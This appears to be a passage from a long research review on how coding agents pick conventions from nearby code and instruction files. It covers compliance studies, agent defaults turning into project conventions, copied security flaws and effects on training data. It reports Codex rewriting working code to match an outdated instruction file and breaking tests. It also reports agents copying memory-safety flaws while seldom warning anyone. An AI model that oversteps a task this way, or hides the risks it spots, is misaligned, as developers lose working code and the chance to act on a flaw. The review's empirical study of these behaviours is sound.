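| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

The new feature concerns tasks, so the agents copied the task files and gave almost no weight to the project files. In all 45 trials where Sonnet had to choose an identifier format and at least one project file used strings, the project files that did so were in its context. Sonnet discussed the conflict in 22 of these trials but still followed the task files.

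In one condition, the agents' own default and all three project files favoured a dictionary for looking up a priority's label, but the task files used if/else chains. The agents copied the chains in 53 of 60 trials. Nothing outside the function depends on how it looks up the label, so the agents can't have been protecting other programs that use the app.

An example's influence also depended on which task file it was in. When Sonnet chose how to name fields, one example in the file that lists tasks led it to adopt the alternative in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in the other task files never did. Moving two string examples from one pair of task files to another raised GPT-6 Sol's use of string identifiers from 0 of 15 trials to 15 of 15. Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect from the location of examples. The researchers don't know why the list file has so much influence, but it may be because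 listing tasks, like fetching one, only reads data.

Project files did matter when they agreed with the task files. The two Claude models put replies inside a `data` field in 17 of 30 trials when only the task files did so, and in all 30 when the project files did too.

### An instruction to follow the code

In the second stage, every prompt told the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the choice in question. Agents followed the conventions in 359 of 360 trials, which shows how faithfully they carry out that instruction. An agent might keep more of its defaults if a developer typed only "add user accounts". Without added guidance, the agents that He and colleagues tested missed most of their projects' norms on matters such as tests and lists of changes. Repeating the second stage with only the feature request would show how much of the effect comes from the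 code itself.

The instruction is less of a problem for the finding about proximity, because it didn't say which files to follow when they conflicted. The preference for the nearest files came from the agents. However, the task files were both closer in subject and grouped together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of grouping.

The researchers repeated the comparison in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, again rewriting the existing code to use one pattern or the other. For error handling, all 945 solutions that passed the tests and fitted one of the two patterns followed the nearest code. For the shape of the reply, 355 of 417 (85%) followed it. This second figure overstates the influence of nearby code, because in half of those trials that code already matched the agents' default, which all 207 solutions kept. When the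 nearby code used a `data` field instead, 148 of 210 solutions (70%) adopted it. In the Go project, GPT-6 Sol adopted it in all 30 trials and Sonnet in none. Agents working in real code can therefore keep their default even when the nearby code consistently follows a different convention.

### Written rules against examples

The third stage tested what a delegator can do when the existing code conflicts with what they want. It tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol on two choices, the identifier and the shape of the reply. A trial succeeded if the new code passed the tests and used the requested implementation.

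| Guidance in the task description | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

With the code example, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all of its 30 trials, while Sonnet succeeded in 8 of 30 and never switched to strings. The comparison also isn't quite fair to examples, because the written rule included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code and the example did not. Adding that statement to the example might have closed much of the gap.

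In a separate experiment, a rule worked in all 60 trials, whether it was in the task description or in an instruction file that the harness loaded. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120.

Agents seem to follow an instruction file over conflicting code even when the file doesn't say it takes priority. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asks for one convention and all the code uses another. For example, the file might say to report progress with `print` when every module uses `logging`. Across the projects, each convention was sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so a model's default couldn't explain the overall result. Claude Code and Codex received only a feature request, and 90.1%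 of their choices matched the file, while 4.2% matched the code.

The agents often followed the file knowingly. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. It rewrote working code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output lower so that malicious text in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. In line with this explanation, a single sentence in the user's personal instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting.

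That sentence suits a team whose file is out of date, which may be common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers never changed 73.8% of AI configuration files after first saving them. But suppose a team has just decided to move from `print` to `logging` and has written the new rule before converting any code. An agent sees the same kind of conflict between the file and the code, but now the file is right. *Precedent or Intent?* counts following the rule as success because it assumes the rule is newer than the code, while *Stale Instruction Files* assumes the rule is older and counts following it as failure. An agent could check the Git history to see which is newer, or ask the user.

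### Compliance in real commits

Those experiments tested a few clear rules that were certain to apply, but real instruction files contain far more. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They used one language model to extract an average of 24 candidate instructions per file, and another to write scripts that check whether a commit follows them. They could test 2,053 instructions. Many others, such as an instruction to run a tool that checks code for mistakes, leave no trace in a commit.

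On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions had a rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. This split is partly because the typical instruction had only three relevant commits. But among instructions with at least five, agents still followed 86.2% either every time or never. With a random 60% chance of following each instruction in each commit, agents would have done so for fewer than 9%.

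Agents that ignored the file could produce a similar split. If such an agent names Python fields `project_id` by default, it will always comply with a rule that asks for such names and never with one that asks for `projectId`. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much compliance comes from the models' defaults, because they never saw what the agents would have written without the instructions. The controlled experiments make it unlikely that agents ignore instruction files entirely, but the 59.8% doesn't measure how much the files change what agents write.

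Faulty checks could also make it look as if agents always or never follow an instruction. The researchers inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a requirement, which would understate compliance. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found no evidence of a violation, which would overstate it.

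Agents followed instructions about how to write code more often (63.6%) than instructions about testing (49.2%), and the difference remained after excluding instructions with few relevant commits. Copilot followed the instructions in its files more often than Claude Code did (66.0% against 52.2%), although the two agents may have been given different instructions.

Long files and sessions probably explain some of the gap between these rates and the near-perfect obedience in the experiments. Yang and colleagues found that models follow a requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many others. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. It also cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. The checks raised compliance to 88.3%,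 from 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. Delegators should therefore use programs to check the rules they care strongly about, where possible.

### Following a rule and solving the task

Instruction files do little for agents' scores on benchmarks, even though agents follow many of the rules in them. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones. They compared agents with no instruction file to agents with a file generated by a model. For the less familiar projects, they also tested files written by the projects' developers.

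Compared with having no file, model-generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones (*p* = 0.038), perhaps because developers know things that a model can't work out from the code. Generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20–23%, and developer-written files by up to 19%.

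The agents did respond to the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap must reflect the projects, since developers are more likely to mention uv if their project depends on it. But agents also ran more tests, read more files and used more project-specific tools when they had an instruction file, and this extra work explains much of the cost.

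A smaller study from July 2026 reached a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex tasks from three Python projects under three conditions, for 288 scored runs. The table shows how many runs passed every test.

| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole instruction file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
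| Project notes that the agent could look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences could easily be due to chance, and with at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Its account of why agents failed is more useful. Khatri examined four tasks that agents came close to passing and found mistakes in design or execution that the project's instruction file couldn't have prevented. In one, the agent wrote a whole optimisation but introduced a bug.

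Instructions can still change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the notes. It also finished about a quarter sooner with either. This result comes from only five tasks, but it suggests why studies disagree about cost. Instructions to test more will slow an agent down, while a warning about a slow test can save time.

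Most benchmarks can't detect whether an agent followed a convention, because their designers want to accept every correct solution. Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, rewrote tests that were too closely tied to the original developers' code. In the third stage of *Precedent or Intent?*, 238 of 240 trials, with and without guidance, passed the functional tests. Scoring only those tests would have shown no effect from the written rule, although it changed the agents' choice in almost every trial. Tests by He and colleagues also showed clearer gains in compliance than in working software.

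These studies therefore don't show that instruction files are useless to a delegator who wants uv or string identifiers, but they suggest leaving out a general description of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner, and recommend that developers include only requirements that agents can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

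### Whose preference the nearest file reflects

An agent that copies the nearest file has abandoned its default, but it may be no closer to what the delegator wants. Suppose that 80% of developers prefer a default and the nearest file departs from it. If the delegator wrote that file, assume that they prefer its approach. If somebody else did, there is still a 20% chance that the delegator shares this minority taste. With a one-in-four chance that the delegator wrote the file, the probability that they prefer its approach is

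0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 40%.

The default is then the better guess about this person's taste, with a 60% chance of being right. The file is the better guess only if there is more than a 37.5% chance that the delegator wrote it. That chance will often be lower in a project with many contributors.

The agent may still be right to copy the file. If the existing task features send integers, a new one that sends strings could break programs that use both, which even a delegator who likes strings would probably want to avoid. Copying the code for the same kind of object is a sensible way to keep the parts of an app compatible. Copying the if/else chains is much harder to justify because they don't affect other programs. In that case, the agents replaced a default they all shared with a habit that may have belonged to a former colleague.

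For the accounts request, suppose the app already has an administrator login page that a contractor built with scrypt. An agent that treats libraries as it treats identifiers would probably use scrypt for customers too, because the login page is the closest code to the new feature. The developer may prefer bcrypt and never have opened the contractor's file. One written rule would probably be enough to get bcrypt, but the developer has to know there is a choice. As in the npm example, the agent should report the choice and not save it as the developer's preference.

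None of these experiments varied who had written the existing code. Researchers could test whether authorship matters by changing only the names in the Git history, so that the nearest example was credited to the delegator in some trials and to a stranger in others. If the agents made the same choices in both cases, they would be giving a stranger's habits as much weight as the delegator's own as evidence of what the delegator wants.

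## When agent-written work becomes the convention later agents copy

The nearest file, which agents copy so readily, may itself be the work of an agent that was guessing.

If the developer of the web app has never said where forms should show errors, an agent's guess can become a convention in five steps.

1. An agent adding user accounts builds a sign-up form that lists every error at the top of the page, because that is its default.
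2. The developer signs up with valid details, sees that the form works and merges the code without thinking about errors.
3. In a new session, an agent adds a password-reset form. It finds the sign-up form, takes it as the closest example and copies the layout.
4. The developer merges that too, so the next agent finds two forms that agree.
5. Another agent writes an instruction file for the project and includes "show form errors at the top of the page". Later agents now have a written rule, which usually overrides even conflicting code.

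The developer would have preferred each error beside its field, but never made the choice. Moving the errors would have taken three minutes after the first step, but takes half an hour once ten forms share the layout.

### Ten files that are evidence of one choice

An agent that infers preferences from code can also become far too confident. Suppose it starts with no idea which layout the developer prefers and assumes that any one form has an 80% chance of matching the developer's preference. Each form with errors at the top then favors that layout by 4 to 1. If the ten forms were independent, the combined odds would be 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1.

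But the first agent would have put errors at the top by default, whatever the developer wanted, and the agents that wrote the other nine forms copied it. The forms would look the same under either preference, so they leave the odds that the developer prefers this layout at 1 to 1. The merges add a little evidence. If the developer had an independent 9% chance of noticing an unwanted layout at each merge, as in the experiment with swapped answers, ten merges without an objection would raise the odds to about 2.6 to 1.

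An agent can avoid most of this error without knowing the project's history. Suppose it allows a 1% chance that all ten forms copy a single default, which was equally likely to be either layout. The odds become

(0.99 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.5), or about 22 to 1.

With a 10% chance of copying, the odds are about 3 to 1. Perfect agreement also suggests copying. If each form independently had an 80% chance of matching what the developer wanted, all ten would match only 11% of the time, whereas copied forms always agree.

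Agents may never calculate such odds, but they can behave as if each copy were separate evidence. In *Precedent or Intent?*, agents followed a pattern more often when more nearby files used it, even though nothing in those files showed whether anyone had chosen it.

### Copied vulnerabilities

Copying is easier to study with security flaws than with form layouts, because hardly any developer wants a flaw. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only how secure the existing code was.

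In the first of two settings, agents built a new web service in a project that already contained up to five finished ones, which they didn't need for the task. The 96 tasks covered 24 services in four programming frameworks. The researchers made two versions of each existing service, one secure and one with vulnerabilities that could also occur in the new service. Across Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, the insecure versions lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no existing services. The secure versions raised it by 4.4 points, so copying also spreads good practice.

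The second setting used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where developers had once made a memory-safety mistake, which can let an attacker crash or take over a program, and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. When it lacked the check, the rate at which five agents wrote secure code was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

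This setting had no neutral version, so the 35.4-point gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. The comparable gap in the first setting is 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues think the gap is larger here because agents had to use the surrounding code to do the task. Agents usually have to do this when a developer asks for a new feature in an existing app.

The agents copied specific patterns rather than becoming careless in general. Neighbours whose types of flaws couldn't occur in the new service had little consistent effect. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, five relevant neighbours had a stronger effect than one, whether that effect was good or bad.

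The researchers then questioned three of the agents about their vulnerable C and C++ code. When asked to check it for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked in a separate branch of the conversation why they had written the code that way, 76.5% of the time they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere. Models' explanations of their own behavior may be wrong, but these fit the experiment's result. The agents seldom volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five models never did.

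These experiments show that agents copy existing code, but the researchers prepared that code themselves and never gave one agent's output to the next as an example. Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could multiply as agents build on one another's work, but they leave that question to future research.

### How much agent-written code goes in unexamined

The loop matters only if agents write a good share of the code and developers merge it without considering the choices in it. Agents' share varies widely between projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026 for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files and commits that name an agent as co-author. They estimate that 22.20–28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent. A project counts as an adopter even if an agent has made only one commit, but the search can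 miss projects whose developers switched off the traces.

In established projects, agents' visible share of pull requests can still be small. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 489 popular Python repositories, each with at least one pull request from an agent. By November 2025, agents had opened 9,428 of the 220,612 closed pull requests, or about 4%, and the projects had merged 7,293 of the agents' requests. In such projects, an agent looking for an example would probably still find one that a person wrote.

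*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as "already ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects and reports that a large proportion of these projects were built almost entirely by agents. New projects also have the fewest conventions, so an agent's first choices are more likely to become the nearest example for later work.

Some evidence suggests that people merge agents' work without examining it. Russo found that 9.6% of agents' resolved pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review, compared with 2.9% of people's in the same repositories. In a broader set of projects, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes.

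Merge time is an imperfect measure of scrutiny. A developer who runs Codex or Claude Code may read the changes before opening a pull request that is then merged quickly, and GitHub wouldn't record that review. Even when a merge takes longer, the reviewer can check that a form works without considering where it shows errors. These data also end in July 2025, before agents became much more capable. The 9.6% is therefore only a rough indication of how often the second step of the loop occurs.

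### Rules that agents write for themselves

An agent can entrench a guess more firmly by writing it down. Robbes and colleagues note that agents sometimes write and later update a project's instruction files. Such files are common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found instructions for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. The figure was 53.5% in the repositories Russo studied, all of which had received pull requests from agents. Neither figure measures how many of the files were written by agents.

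Once a rule is in the file, it tends to stay. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in files from 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed in rewrites, where a single commit removed at least three-quarters of a file. Outside those rewrites, the older an instruction was, the less likely developers were to delete it. Chakrabarti estimates from this pattern that about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually.

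His explanation is that people forget why a rule exists, so they can't tell whether removing it is safe. Other explanations are possible, such as useful rules surviving longer, though the ones he tested fitted the data less well. Only 0.9% of the instructions recorded a reason. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, perhaps because they remembered the reasons. If an agent wrote the rule about form errors, there never was a reason that someone on the team could remember.

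Some teams deliberately turn mistakes into rules. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe an instruction file for more than 35 connected services, which grew from 5 to 18 general rules in a few weeks. By their own count, only seven of the rules came from human reviewers, although they present the rules as the product of human review. Four came from automated review tools, four were "self-discovered" and three followed errors in live systems. Across 11 later sessions, the agents didn't repeat any of the nine kinds of mistake the researchers tracked. The study didn't compare these sessions with any run without the rules, and most of the published examples concern bugs rather than taste.

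Even a rule that began with a real mistake can outlast its purpose. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded failures over six weeks in his own repository, where three agent tools worked under shared rules. He later replayed five of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the rule or automatic check he had added in response. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those it avoided the old mistake even without the fix. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one repository and three runs per condition. His system had no automatic way to retire a rule, so obsolete rules stayed until he removed them.

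### Looking for the loop in real projects

In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), the closest experiment to the full loop, agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code. By its measures, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 Python repositories, and its structure had deteriorated twice as much. Better prompts gave the agents a cleaner start but didn't stop the decline. The results show that early choices can cause trouble for an agent that builds on them, but not how much of the decline comes from copying. An agent could also write worse code because the program has become harder to understand.

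Field evidence is more reassuring about quality. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' rates didn't differ significantly from people's. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's did. The feared accumulation of bad code therefore didn't appear on these measures, though the study covered only three months and fairly popular projects.

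Low revert rates are weaker evidence that developers got what they wanted, since few would revert a working form just because of its layout. The study also didn't measure whether later changes copied the merged code.

Nobody appears to have traced a choice from an agent's first default through later agents' copies, then asked the developer whether they wanted it. We therefore don't know how often this whole sequence occurs, how many copies a typical default produces or how much harder each copy makes the default to remove. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that researchers could use the traces agents leave to study repositories over time.

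An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would ask developers for their preferences on twenty harmless choices, then have an agent start a project without seeing the answers. Fresh sessions would add ten features, and the developers would merge or correct each one as usual. The researchers could count how many unwanted defaults spread and how many objections it took to remove them. In a second group, they would replace the first agent's choices with the opposite ones before the second session. The agents would be copying if the later features followed the replacements, and repeating a shared default if the features returned to the original choices.

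### From repositories to training data

Agents could also spread their defaults between unrelated projects. Developers publish agent-written code, AI companies train new models on public code, and those models may learn the earlier models' defaults as common practice.

Some evidence supports the first part of this wider loop. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case (such as `load_user_data`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the models tested favour snake_case more than human programmers do. But Xu and colleagues also found that some naming trends began before language models became popular. Python's official style guide also recommends snake_case for functions, so programmers may have adopted it for other reasons.

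Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied more projects and six programming languages. Naming styles varied 19.7% less among Python repositories created in the third quarter of 2025 than among those created in early 2023. Styles also converged in the other languages, though at different times and to different degrees. Repositories whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool used the style already common in their language more often. In Python, 80.2% of their function names used snake_case, compared with 73.2% in other Python repositories. In JavaScript, the figures for camelCase, the customary style, were 84.0% and 81.0%.

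Models seem to reinforce each language's majority style more than they impose one style on everyone. The evidence is only correlational, because a commit message can mention Claude without Claude having written the code, and people who use AI tools may differ in other ways. Local habits also survived. In five of the six languages, developers closely connected through shared projects still named things more similarly than those who weren't.

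Neither study tested whether this code changed the defaults of later models. To test that, researchers would have to train similar models with and without agent-written code and compare their defaults. If the effect is real, it would complicate the case for a shared default. A vendor that counts public code to measure what is typical would partly be counting code written by its own earlier models. A default could then become the typical choice even if nobody had asked people what they prefer.

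### When a copied convention is worth keeping

The main argument against worrying about this loop is that consistency helps people, whoever began it, which is also the argument for following project rules. The app's users benefit too, because they learn where to look for errors. If the agents' first choice was good, copying it spreads the benefit, as happened with the secure neighbours in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

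A developer may be right to keep a convention they would have rejected at the start. Suppose an unwanted layout wastes one minute of the developer's time on each new form, and changing an existing form takes three minutes. If the developer changes the layout when there is only one form, they recover the time after three more forms. Once there are ten, changing them all takes thirty minutes, which the developer recovers only after thirty more. If the app will need only five more, they should keep the layout.

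As in the npm example, the next agent can follow the convention without recording it as the developer's preference. If the team later redesigns every form, keeping the old layout will no longer save work.

The argument doesn't cover the missing safety checks. Consistency is no benefit when every file has the same vulnerability, and each new copy gives attackers another opening. Agents therefore need to distinguish conventions people rely on from flaws that happen to recur. Prompts were a poor way to get them to do this in the vulnerability study. Compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, a warning not to copy bugs reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code, but also the benefit from secure neighbouring code. In the C and C++ projects, a gap of 11 to 32 points remained after either this warning or a general reminder about security. Fixing the existing code first is more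 reliable, because agents then have a good example to copy.

### Recording who chose a convention

Teams can make a guess easier to change by recording where each rule came from. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe a format that includes the rule's reason, its scope, the date, the kind of event that prompted it and a reference to the original review comment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every instruction also have an owner, a trigger for reviewing it and a condition for deleting it. If a rule were marked "agent's default, no reviewer", a later developer would know that they could change it without overruling a colleague.

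Chakrabarti used an artificial setting to test the effect of recording the reason for each instruction. Models maintained a list of instructions over 51 rounds while trying to meet hidden requirements, such as using a word exactly five times. Without comments, the list ended up 211.3% longer than the reference list. With comments that recorded the failure behind each instruction, it was 1.4% longer and worked equally well. The model that edited the list could see the comments, but the model that followed it could not, so the comments didn't add to the instructions it had to obey.

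An agent's default did not come from such a failure, so it has to be recorded as something nobody chose. A quotation from the developer or a link to a review comment is harder to invent than a reason, and easier to check. Even an accurate label may have little effect if agents are left to interpret it, as happened with notes about users in the tests of HabitusMem.

Periodic review can catch other problems. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had agents search his repository for outdated statements, and a single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the 47 he knew of. At least 93% of its reports were correct. The test was probably easier than most, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47. More importantly, such an audit looks for statements that contradict the files or their history. If the rule puts errors at the top and all ten forms comply, the audit finds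 no contradiction. Only the developer can say that the rule is unwanted, so the reviewer also has to ask them which conventions they chose.

Requiring a person's approval for each new rule may not be enough. The agents in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository could add records freely but needed his permission to change a rule. This gives a developer a chance to object, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites research in which users approved 93% of agents' permission prompts. As with Aporia's questions, approval given without thought could make the agent's guess look like a considered choice.

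Marking unconfirmed choices from the start would be better. After building the sign-up form, the agent could add a line to a shared list: "Form errors at top of page: agent's default, not confirmed." Later agents could copy the layout for consistency but would treat it as one unconfirmed choice, however many forms used it. If the developer confirmed it, the agent would record their answer, including whether it applied only to this app. No one has yet tested whether agents would use such a list correctly, and a list of every small choice would soon be too long to read.

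The earlier rule for when to ask can help an agent decide which choices to raise with the developer. Fixing one form may take too little time to justify a question, but fixing ten with the same layout may justify one. An agent should therefore count the likely copies when it estimates how much work a wrong guess would create, and ask before it writes the first form.
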